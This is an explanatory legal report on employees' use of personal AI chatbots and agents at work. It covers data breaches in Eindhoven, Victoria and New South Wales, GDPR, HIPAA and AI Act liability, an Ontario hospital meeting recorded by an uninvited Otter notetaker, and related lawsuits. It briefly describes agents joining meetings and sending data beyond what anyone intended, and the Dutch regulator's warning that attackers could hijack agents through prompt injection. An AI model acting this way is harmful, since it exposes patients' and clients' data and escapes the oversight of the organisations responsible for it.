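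The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was already supervising Eindhoven more closely than usual. According to its letter *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), it began doing so in March 2023 and extended the supervision in April 2024. It was checking five things, including how the city handled data breaches and how long it kept data.

Other organisations have had breaches like Eindhoven's. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* reports that the AP has received a growing number of breach notifications about chatbots at work. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, an employee at a telecom company put a file with customers' addresses into a chatbot. The AP found that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. Organisations notified the AP of 39,407 breaches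 of all kinds in 2025, of which only 2,428 resulted from cyberattacks, according to the AP's *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*.

### Victoria

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report to help the Children's Court decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences. The report described how the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" cited as evidence that the parents cared for the child well.

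The worker's manager signed the report. About a week later, a lawyer at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment, and the department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change the outcome for the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. According to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), nobody could check this because an organisation cannot see what its staff type into ChatGPT. OVIC still concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details. The passages that looked like ChatGPT's work were full of names, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had entered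 clients' names when showing them how to use the tool.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The figure is rough because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT or a careless colleague had written a bad document. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device in the second half of 2023. The department's chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

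OVIC found that the department had breached two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse, loss and unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed out that it had a code of conduct and online privacy training, and that the worker had broken its technology policy. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general rules whether they could use a tool as new as ChatGPT. At the time, the department had no specific rule on such tools, did not block them, and had briefed only managers and leaders on the risks.

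By the time of the investigation, the department had issued guidance telling staff not to enter client or case information into public AI tools. OVIC considered the guidance insufficient for child protection, partly because the department had almost no way of knowing whether staff followed it. The guidance also told staff to weigh the risks and benefits themselves, which OVIC thought weakened its prohibitions.

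OVIC judged the breaches serious and issued a compliance notice requiring six actions. By 24 September 2024, the department had to forbid child protection staff to use such AI tools for work. From 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026, it had to block 15 named tools (including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), scan for similar new ones, and keep staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to tell OVIC when it had taken these steps and report every six months on how well they worked. The department accepted that it had breached both principles.

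Victoria's ban on Microsoft 365 Copilot went further than Eindhoven's response, which was to steer staff towards Copilot. A business account puts a contract in place with the outside company that receives the data, but it does not stop an AI system from mistaking evidence of abuse for good parenting. OVIC said this error occurred because language models do not reason. That explanation is outdated, but OVIC's findings rest on the department's lack of controls.

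OVIC's wider guidance for the state's public sector, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (June 2026), warns that entering personal information into a public tool may breach the rules on use, disclosure, security and sending data outside Victoria. If the tool generates personal information, this counts as a new collection by the organisation, which must then meet the duties that apply to collection. A sentence the tool makes up about a parent can therefore cause a privacy problem even if the employee entered no names.

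### The New South Wales contractor

A case in neighbouring New South Wales clearly involved a personal account. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary contractor at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, the state's disaster recovery agency, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet contained information about 2,031 people in a housing programme, including dates of birth, addresses and some health information. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the contractor uploaded the file to their personal account, in breach of government IT policy.

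The agency found no sign that anyone else had obtained the data. It has since restricted manual downloads from its core systems, which would help against both chatbots and agents. It also offered to pay reasonable costs of replacing identity documents, according to Teiss' *NSW Reconstruction Authority reports data breach linked to former contractor’s use of*, although the file contained no passport or driving licence numbers. People affected can lodge a privacy complaint or ask the agency to review its conduct, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's breach notice (2026).

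### What an agent would change

In all three breaches, people chose what to upload to a chatbot. An agent connected to the Victorian department's files could have collected the material itself, including records about other families that turned up in its search. It could also have emailed the draft to the court before the manager or the lawyer saw it.

Blocking websites, as Eindhoven and the Victorian department did, also works less well against agents. A block stops an employee from opening ChatGPT on the office network. But if she has already connected her personal account to her work mailbox, she can start the agent from her own phone, and the data pass directly between the provider's servers and those of the email service, bypassing the office network. To stop this, the employer has to revoke the account's access to the mailbox.

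An agent leaves a more detailed record than a worker who pastes text and later denies it, because the agent's history may show which files it opened. But when the agent runs in a personal account, only the employee and the provider can see that history.

### Who is the controller

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for personal data, and the employer remains the controller in most cases of shadow AI. In its Guidelines 07/2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, presumes that an organisation is the controller for whatever its employees do with personal data in the course of its activities. Employees are normally neither controllers nor processors. They act under the employer's authority, and the GDPR allows them to process data only on the employer's instructions.

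The position changes if an employee uses the data for her own purposes. In the EDPB's example, an employee who takes data to set up her own company exceeds her authority and becomes a controller herself, with the liability that brings. In 2019, the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer, rather than the police, €1,400 for looking up a driver's details for private reasons.

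An account manager who uses her personal Claude account to write renewal letters falls between these cases. She may have broken a clear ban, but she was doing her employer's work. The EDPB's test depends mainly on purpose, so the employer probably remains the controller. If she leaves for a competitor, keeps the chats and uses the client list they contain, she becomes a controller too.

The employer was the controller of the mailbox and had to keep it secure, even though it never chose Claude. It could argue that it therefore did not decide how the data would be processed, which may be true of the processing inside Claude. The employee cannot rely on the GDPR's exemption for private and household activities, because writing to clients is work.

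### The provider's role and the missing contract

The provider of a consumer account is normally a controller in its own right, because it decides how long to keep the data and whether to use them for safety checks or training, subject to the choices it offers the user. Anthropic, for example, describes itself as a controller in its privacy policy.

But the EDPB looks beyond the label in a privacy policy to what each party actually does, and the same company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. When Claude drafts a renewal letter, Anthropic does much the same work for a Pro subscriber as for an Enterprise customer, for whom it is a processor. A court could therefore treat Anthropic as a processor when Claude drafts the letter and as a controller when Anthropic trains its models.

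A finding that Anthropic was its processor would not help the employer much. Under the data processing agreement that Article 28 requires, the processor must, among other things, follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential, help with breaches and requests from individuals, delete or return the data at the end, and allow audits. An employer with no contract has none of these promises. The EDPB also considers the lack of a contract a breach of the GDPR by both sides, so an employer that won this argument in court would also have shown that it broke Article 28.

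If Anthropic is a controller, no Article 28 contract is necessary, but disclosing client data to it requires a legal basis, such as the client's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the client's own. The disclosure must also be compatible with the purpose for which the employer collected the data. An employer that did not know about the disclosure will struggle to show that it considered these requirements. The conditions are stricter for health data and other specially protected categories, which made the files from Eindhoven's youth services particularly problematic.

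An employer that encourages staff to use personal accounts might even become a joint controller with the provider. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online shop shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data because it had embedded Facebook's "Like" button for its own commercial benefit. By analogy, a firm that pays for its employees' Claude Pro subscriptions may share responsibility for passing client data to the provider. This reasoning is harder to apply to a firm that didn't know its staff were using personal accounts.

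### Security and the employer's defence

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. They must also take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on the controller's instructions. The regulation does not require organisations to block ChatGPT or adopt a particular policy, and a small shop does not need the same measures as a child protection agency. As in Victoria, the authorities consider whether the measures were reasonable for the data in question.

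The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, that a breach does not in itself prove that security was inadequate. But the employer, as controller, has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It needs evidence such as training records, a list of the apps connected to staff accounts or a setting that blocks unapproved ones. A written ban may not be enough if the default settings let every employee connect any AI service to their mailbox.

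An employer cannot escape liability just by showing that an employee disobeyed. In *GP v juris* (C-741/21, 2024), a German lawyer had told the legal database company juris to stop sending him advertising. Juris kept sending it and suggested, among other explanations, that an employee had not followed instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller must ensure its staff apply its instructions correctly. To avoid paying compensation, the company must prove that no breach of its own duties caused the damage.

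The ruling leaves a careful employer room to defend itself. Suppose a firm blocked all unapproved connections, trained its staff and checked regularly, but an employee photographed her screen at home and gave the pictures to her personal agent. The firm could argue that its own conduct had nothing to do with the leak. That argument would be much weaker if the firm had only sent staff one email about AI in 2024.

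### Breach notices

A personal data breach under the GDPR includes accidental loss and unauthorised disclosure as well as hacking. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. *How to prevent a data breach*, from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), says a business must record a breach in its own register even if it does not have to report it.

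The EDPB says the 72 hours begin when the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. When staff use personal accounts, it may take months for an employer to become reasonably certain. A processor would have to notify the employer without undue delay, but a provider that is a separate controller has no such duty towards the employer. If hackers stole Claude Pro users' chats, Anthropic might have to notify an authority and the subscribers, but employers whose data were in those chats would depend on their staff to tell them.

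### Damages

Anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation under Article 82. The Court of Justice has set no minimum level of seriousness for that damage, but the claimant must prove it occurred. In *juris*, the Court confirmed that a breach alone is not enough and held that courts should not use the criteria for fines to set damages, because damages are meant to compensate people rather than punish the company.

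A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), staff at an electronics shop handed a customer's documents to the wrong person, who returned them within about half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation if the recipient evidently never looked at the data. An employer whose agent sends a file to the wrong address should therefore obtain a credible written confirmation that the recipient deleted it unread.

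Awards for individuals tend to be small, so the total becomes serious only when many people claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for example, suggested in November 2024 that around €100 could be appropriate for losing control of one's data in a large leak from Facebook.

If several controllers or processors are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for the full amount. One that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. This right comes from Article 82, so an employer can use it against a provider even without a contract, as long as the provider also broke the GDPR and shares responsibility for the damage.

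### Fines

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. Breaches of the duties on processor contracts, security and notification can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, such as having a legal basis, the limits are €20 million and 4%. The authorities consider how sensitive the data is, how many people were affected, what the organisation did to limit the harm and how well it cooperated.

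Actual fines are usually much lower. According to Enforcement Tracker's entry *Arnhem and Nijmegen University of Applied Sciences*, the AP fined the university €175,000 in December 2025 for inadequate security that led to a data breach.

The Court of Justice decided in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Management need not have known about the breach, because the company is liable for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf. An employer could argue that an employee who used a forbidden AI agent was not acting on its behalf, but this is unlikely to persuade an authority if she was doing her normal job.

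### A worked example: 3,000 customers and the wrong recipient

Suppose a Dutch garden supplies firm with 40 employees sells to private customers. One of its sales staff has connected her personal Claude Pro account to her work mailbox and allowed Claude to send mail without asking. She tells Claude to send the week's delivery addresses to a driver called Jansen. Claude attaches the full customer file, with the names, addresses, phone numbers and orders of 3,000 people, and sends it to a different Jansen at another company. He replies at 10:00 on Tuesday to ask what the file is.

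The firm must notify the AP because it is the controller. It should do so by 10:00 on Friday, even if the employee does not tell her manager until Wednesday, since the AP might treat her knowledge as the firm's. If Jansen is a trusted business contact and confirms that he deleted the file unread, the firm may be able to justify not notifying, but it must still record the breach. It would probably not have to write to all 3,000 customers, since a list of garden orders rarely creates a high risk, but it might have to if the file included bank details or notes about customers' health.

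The notification should also mention that Anthropic received the file. Eindhoven reported its staff's uploads as a data breach even though no file had gone to the wrong recipient, and the sales assistant's connection raises the same problem. Anthropic would probably argue that it has nothing to notify, because nobody broke into its systems and Claude used a permission the employee had given it.

| Who claims | From whom | Basis | Main obstacle |
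|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The firm | Article 82 | They must prove actual damage |
| Customers | Anthropic | Article 82, if it broke the GDPR as controller or processor | They must show that its own breach harmed them |
| Customers | The employee | National liability law | She is probably not a controller, and the firm has more money |
| The firm | Anthropic | Its share of damages already paid, or negligence | Anthropic must be at fault, and no contract defines its duties |
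| The firm | The employee | Employment law | Dutch law requires intent or deliberate recklessness |
| The employee | Anthropic | The consumer terms | The liability cap, and little loss of her own |

If 60 customers each proved damage of €100, the firm would owe €6,000. If all 3,000 did, perhaps in a collective action, it would owe €300,000. A Dutch court would not have to follow the German figure, and many customers would struggle to show any damage if Jansen never opened the file. The firm could easily spend more on lawyers, technical investigators and letters to customers than on compensation.

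To recover part of the €300,000 from Anthropic, the firm would have to show that Anthropic had broken the GDPR in a way that contributed to the damage, for example through inadequate safeguards against misdirected mail. If a court put Anthropic's share at 20%, the firm could claim €60,000. The cap in the consumer terms should not apply unless the firm had authorised the employee to accept them on its behalf. But Anthropic would argue that the employee had turned off the approval step that would have shown her the wrong address. No court appears to have divided responsibility for an agent's mistake in this way, so suing would be a considerable risk for a small firm.

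The firm is unlikely to recover anything from the employee. Under Dutch law, employees have to compensate their employer for damage they cause in their work only if they acted intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. Letting an agent send mail unchecked was careless, but she expected it to reach the right person. A clear ban and repeated warnings would strengthen the firm's case, though mainly for disciplining or dismissing her. In Germany, she might have to pay part of the damage for ordinary negligence and most or all of it for gross negligence, depending partly on her salary.

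The AP could also fine the firm for inadequate security. The maximum is in theory €10 million, because this exceeds 2% of a small firm's turnover, but any fine must be proportionate. The firm's best defence would be that it had restricted which apps staff could connect, limited access to the customer file and reported the breach on time.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an early assessment of agentic AI in January 2026, though not formal guidance. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for data protection however autonomously an agent acts. It warned that they may define an agent's purpose so broadly that the agent handles far more personal data than a task requires. An instruction such as "keep my clients happy" could justify reading almost anything in a mailbox.

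Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, followed in February with detailed guidance for organisations that want to use agents. In its view, an agent is a means of processing data, and the organisation that chooses it remains responsible. The guidance covers what an agent remembers from one task to the next, which outside services it can reach and when a person should step in. An employer can set these limits in a business account, but not in a personal account, where the employee and the provider set them.

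In the same month, the Dutch AP warned users directly about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their email, files and online accounts. The AP advised against using it or similar experimental agents on systems with sensitive or confidential data, because attackers could take control through prompt injection or malicious add-ons. That advice fits an employee's work laptop well, but it concerned experimental software more than the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to subscribers.

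### Deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems even if they handle no personal data. Its counterpart to the GDPR's controller is the deployer, defined as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The exception depends on the activity, not the account. An employee who plans a holiday with Claude Pro is not a deployer, but the Act covers her use of the same account to write to clients.

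It is less clear whether the employee or her employer is then the deployer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices link authority over a system to responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. An organisation is therefore the deployer when its staff use an AI system under its procedures and control. A firm that tells staff to use their own subscriptions fits this description, but a firm that doesn't know about the subscriptions could argue that the employee is the deployer.

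The answer matters little for most office work, because the Act reserves its heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, assign people to oversee them, and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. An employer would find them hard to meet if the agent ran in an employee's personal account, because the employer would have no access to the logs.

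Using a general chatbot for a high-risk task can also make the user a provider under the Act, with much heavier duties. VNG's *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (2025), an analysis by the association of Dutch municipalities, expects municipalities to be mainly deployers but warns that they could become providers by using ChatGPT or Copilot in a high-risk area, such as deciding who gets access to essential services. If a social worker used her personal ChatGPT account to decide who should receive a benefit, without telling her municipality, the municipality might face the argument that it had become a provider, though it could reply that it had never put the system to that use.

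### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Controllers would have to notify the authority of a breach only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The garden supplies firm might then not have to notify the AP. Authorities would receive fewer reports of minor leaks from personal accounts, the kind of reports that led the AP to warn employers.

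The package would also make it clearer that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems with personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. This could strengthen a provider's legal position when it receives client data through an employee's account. The employer would still have no contract with the provider, and a client who does not know that Claude has read her mail would have little chance to object.

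In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the higher threshold and longer deadline for breach notices but opposed the package's narrower definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the changes before they can become law. Until the new rules apply, employers have 72 hours to report a breach.

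## A hospital meeting recorded by a former doctor's notetaker: health privacy rules

Health privacy law generally makes a hospital responsible for protecting its patients' data, even from an AI agent that nobody at the hospital chose. In September 2024, a notetaking agent joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital. It belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital more than a year earlier. The agent recorded doctors discussing seven patients and emailed the results to the people on the invitation list.

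### How the agent got in

A notetaking agent joins video calls and writes transcripts and summaries. Otter.ai, an American company, makes one that works with Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams. It can read its user's calendar, follow the link to a scheduled meeting even if the user does not attend, and share the summary with the other participants afterwards.

According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital, the doctor broke hospital policy by using his personal email address for the group that held hepatology rounds, where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. When he left the hospital in June 2023, the organiser did not remove him from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his private calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own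 device. On 23 September the agent found the meeting link, joined the rounds and recorded them without notice.

Nobody at the meeting had asked the agent to attend. The law professor Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor had not gone to the rounds since leaving. He probably did not mean to send the agent, because the commissioner's office described the recording as inadvertent.

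The hospital learned of the recording because Otter emailed a summary and a link to the transcript after the meeting. The transcript contained the patients' names, sex, diagnoses, treatment and medical notes. If Otter had sent the summary only to its user, the hospital might never have found out.

### What the hospital did, and what it left to the doctor

The hospital cancelled the invitation and told everyone on the recipient list to delete the email. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the doctor may not have been the only former colleague still receiving invitations.

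On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner's office and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent the letter for one of them to an estate trustee. It knew of no trustee for the other, so it put the letter in that patient's electronic record.

The former doctor confirmed that he had removed all hospital material from his own accounts and devices. But when the hospital told him to ask Otter to delete the recording, he did not respond. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted it.

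The commissioner's office thought the hospital, as custodian of the patients' data, should itself have written to Otter, and told the hospital to do so now. It also wanted the hospital to change its breach procedure so that its privacy office contacts the provider immediately in such cases. An employer should therefore ask the provider to delete the data even when the account belongs to someone else, though the provider may refuse. The office's letter was addressed to the hospital and contained no demands of Otter.

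If Otter keeps the recording, it might also use it to train its AI. Scassa explains that Ontario's health privacy law requires a patient's express consent before a hospital shares their data to train a third party's AI. Some suppliers say they train only on de-identified data, but removing names does not meet Ontario's definition if someone could foreseeably identify the patient from what remains. A transcript about an unusual liver disease at one hospital might not meet that definition.

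The commissioner's office closed its letter with recommendations rather than a fine, and asked for a progress report by 27 January 2026. It has been able to impose administrative fines since January 2024. According to Mondaq's *PHIPA Decision 298*, the office first used this power in a different kind of case, in which a physician misused a shared records system to search for newborn boys so that he could offer their parents circumcisions.

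### Which safeguards would have kept the agent out

The hospital could have prevented the recording by removing the doctor from the invitation in June 2023. Closing a work account, the usual step when someone leaves, does not stop invitations sent to a private address. The commissioner's office told the hospital to audit its procedure for departing staff and make sure that it also ends access to calendar invitations.

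The meeting also had no effective check on who joined. The commissioner's office recommended requiring a lobby for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant. This would probably have kept Otter out, unless the host had admitted an unfamiliar name on a list of dozens.

Some of the hospital's measures would have made less difference. The hospital used a firewall to block Otter and similar tools on its premises, but the former doctor's agent did not need the hospital's network. It also updated its privacy training to cover AI tools and warn of fines of up to C$200,000 for individuals and C$1 million for organisations. The doctor had taken the training in 2021 and 2022, when it did not mention AI, and he would not have seen the new version because he had left. These measures are more useful against a current employee who brings a personal notetaker to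 work. The most relevant addition to the hospital's policy is an instruction to check the participant list for unapproved AI tools before anyone discusses a patient.

Approving a tool also gives a hospital a chance to question its supplier. Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes*, a law firm's summary of Canadian guidance, suggests asking whether the supplier trains on the data, where it stores them, whether it destroys the audio after transcription and whether it must report breaches. The hospital had never approved Otter, so nobody there asked the company these questions.

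### The same meeting under HIPAA

If the hospital had been in Ohio, the main law would have been the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. HIPAA applies to covered entities: health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that bill electronically, as almost every hospital does.

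HIPAA also applies to business associates, which are outside companies that handle patient data for a covered entity. The two must sign a business associate agreement before the company receives any data. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches, much as a data processing agreement does under the GDPR.

The Ohio hospital would have had no agreement with Otter and no other ground under HIPAA for letting the company receive patient information. HHS could therefore treat the recording as an impermissible disclosure to Otter and to the former doctor. The hospital would gain little by arguing that it disclosed nothing and that Otter intruded, because HIPAA's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access, and its security rule calls for procedures to end access when staff leave.

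HHS would have less authority over Otter, which was probably not a business associate because the agent was working for the former doctor, not for the hospital. The answer may be different if a nurse uses her personal ChatGPT account to write up patient notes for her employer. HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud services said that a company storing patient data for a covered entity is a business associate even without a contract. A company that didn't know it had such data has a defense if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. OpenAI could therefore become a business associate without intending to, but the nurse's hospital would still have broken the rules by having no agreement.

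Under HIPAA, an impermissible disclosure is presumed to be a reportable breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The hospital has to consider how sensitive the data are, who received them, whether anyone actually obtained or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. It could hardly show a low probability here, because the transcript contained diagnoses, 12 emails had gone unanswered and Otter still had a recording.

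It would then have to notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If staff noticed Otter's email on the day of the meeting, the deadline would have been 22 November 2024, and the Ontario hospital's letters of 17 December would have been 25 days late. But its report to the regulator would have been early, because a hospital can report a breach affecting fewer than 500 people up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

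### What HHS could charge

HIPAA penalties depend on how much the organisation was at fault. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets the current amounts, which apply to penalties imposed since 28 January 2026. These amounts should still be in force because OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled the next round of inflation adjustments.

| Degree of fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Reduced annual cap, before inflation |
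|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

The regulation sets an annual cap of $2,190,294 for repeated violations of the same provision, whatever the degree of fault. But HHS announced in 2019 that it would apply the lower caps in the last column. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) notes that HHS has still not written the lower caps into the regulation.

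The Ohio hospital would argue that it could not have known about the agent. HHS could answer that reasonable diligence includes taking a departed doctor off an invitation, which would put the case in the second row of the table. If HHS counted one violation per patient, the minimum penalty would be $10,227. The maximum would be $511,077, but the reduced cap would lower that to about $100,000 plus inflation. Late letters to patients would be a separate violation.

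In a 2018 settlement over similar mistakes, Pagosa Springs Medical Center in Colorado paid HHS $111,400 after a former employee kept access to an online scheduling calendar containing data on 557 patients. The hospital also had no business associate agreement with the calendar's supplier. The case did not involve an AI agent, but HIPAA's rules on disclosure do not depend on the technology.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they would have to rely on state-law claims such as breach of confidence or negligence. A hospital may pay more in those cases than it pays HHS.

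### Which AI accounts a hospital can use

A business account may not be enough for patient data. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the accounts for which the company offers a business associate agreement, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace", ChatGPT for Clinicians, and the API with modified data retention. Free, Plus and Pro are not on the list. OpenAI says it does not offer the agreement for ChatGPT Business, so a small medical practice on that plan cannot lawfully give OpenAI patient data, even though it has a contract with the company.

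In early 2026, Anthropic similarly offered agreements for its API and for a version of Claude Enterprise set up for HIPAA, but not for its individual plans or Claude Team.

ChatGPT for Clinicians complicates the division between personal and business accounts, because eligible clinicians can accept an agreement with OpenAI individually. This suits a doctor with her own practice, who is usually the covered entity herself. But a doctor employed by a hospital handles the hospital's data, so it is doubtful whether an agreement she signed for herself would satisfy the hospital's duty to have one. She would also be using a tool that her employer may not have approved and cannot control.

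Even in an eligible account, the agreement covers only some of what an agent can do. It includes OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, and ChatGPT Record, which transcribes meetings. It excludes tasks triggered automatically by activity in a connected app, and browser use by ChatGPT Work in the cloud. Administrators can turn on the excluded features, but staff must not use them with patient data. A hospital could therefore let ChatGPT take notes at hepatology rounds, but not let it summarise every patient email as it arrives.

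The agreement also leaves the hospital with most of the responsibility for using the agent properly. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify the information it provides and may not rely primarily or solely on that information when making decisions about a patient.

### Why a health chatbot may fall outside HIPAA

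Whether HIPAA protects health data depends on who holds the data and on whose behalf. HIPAA covers a hospital's copy of a patient's blood test result. If she downloads the result and uploads it to her own chatbot account, HIPAA does not normally apply to the chatbot provider's copy, because the provider is working for her rather than for a covered entity such as the hospital.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT. Separate storage and stricter privacy settings do not make a consumer service a business associate, though they may protect the data well. Other laws still apply, including the Federal Trade Commission's rules on deceptive practices and on breaches of personal health records, and some state health data laws.

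The name might lead a nurse to assume that a health feature in her personal account is safe for a patient's discharge summary. Her hospital is still a covered entity, so uploading the summary without an agreement would be an impermissible disclosure by the hospital, even though her own test results in the same account are outside HIPAA.

### The lawsuits against Otter

In the United States, people recorded by notetakers have sued the suppliers. Justin Brewer, who had never had an Otter account, filed *Brewer v. Otter.ai* in August 2025 after another participant's notetaker recorded him on a call. The federal court in northern California combined his case with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

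The plaintiffs allege that Otter's agent joins meetings automatically, records people without their consent and creates voiceprints that identify them in later meetings. They also object that Otter trains its AI on the recordings. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to obtain consent from colleagues and others on the call. The former doctor whose notetaker recorded the Ontario rounds was not there to ask for consent.

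Otter argued that it cannot be an eavesdropper because it only provides a service to the person who uses it. Judge Eumi Lee did not accept this argument at such an early stage. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. A supplier that does this looks more like a third party listening in than the customer's tape recorder.

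On 13 August 2026, Lee let the claims under federal and Californian wiretap law and the Illinois law on biometric data go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. O'Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, adds that the invasion-of-privacy claim survived only for a plaintiff who had been on a call with a medical provider. The others had described their calls as "sensitive", which was not enough. Lee decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so Otter may still win.

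The federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. On the facts of the Ontario meeting, Otter might fail even the federal test, because its user had not taken part and was arguably not a party who could consent. But the claim would probably belong to the doctors whose words Otter recorded. The seven patients were discussed but did not speak, so they might have no claim under wiretap law.

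The risk to an organisation whose own staff use a notetaker is less clear. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, warns that a client could sue the firm directly and claim $10,000 under federal law or $5,000 per violation in California. In January 2026, however, the court in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which concerned AI analysis of dental patients' phone calls, held that Heartland was not liable under the federal law merely for using the service, as Inside Class Actions reported. The court also considered the use of call data to refine the AI "at minimum incidental" to providing the service, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's emphasis on training. But Heartland had chosen the service as a company, and an employer whose staff bring their own notetakers would find it harder to argue that the recording was part of its ordinary business.

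Newer notetakers may be harder to notice than Otter's. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026 in the same court, the plaintiff alleges that Granola's software captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the call. Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that Granola offers notices to other participants, but that users allegedly have to turn them on. The lobby that the Ontario commissioner's office recommended would be useless against such software, because the host would admit a doctor who was entitled to attend and could not see that her laptop was also sending the patients' diagnoses to Granola.

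## Financial firms and records kept outside their systems

Financial firms must protect their customers' data and keep records of much of their business, and an employee who uses a personal AI account for work can put the firm in breach of both duties. The closest precedent is a US campaign against "off-channel" messages, in which regulators fined firms more than $2 billion because staff did business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms could not record. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a financial firm because its staff used a consumer AI account.

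### The rule and the fines

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires US brokerage firms to keep communications that relate to their "business as such", including internal ones, for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep a narrower set of communications, mainly about advice, orders and clients' money, for five years. Neither rule exempts communications on an employee's own phone.

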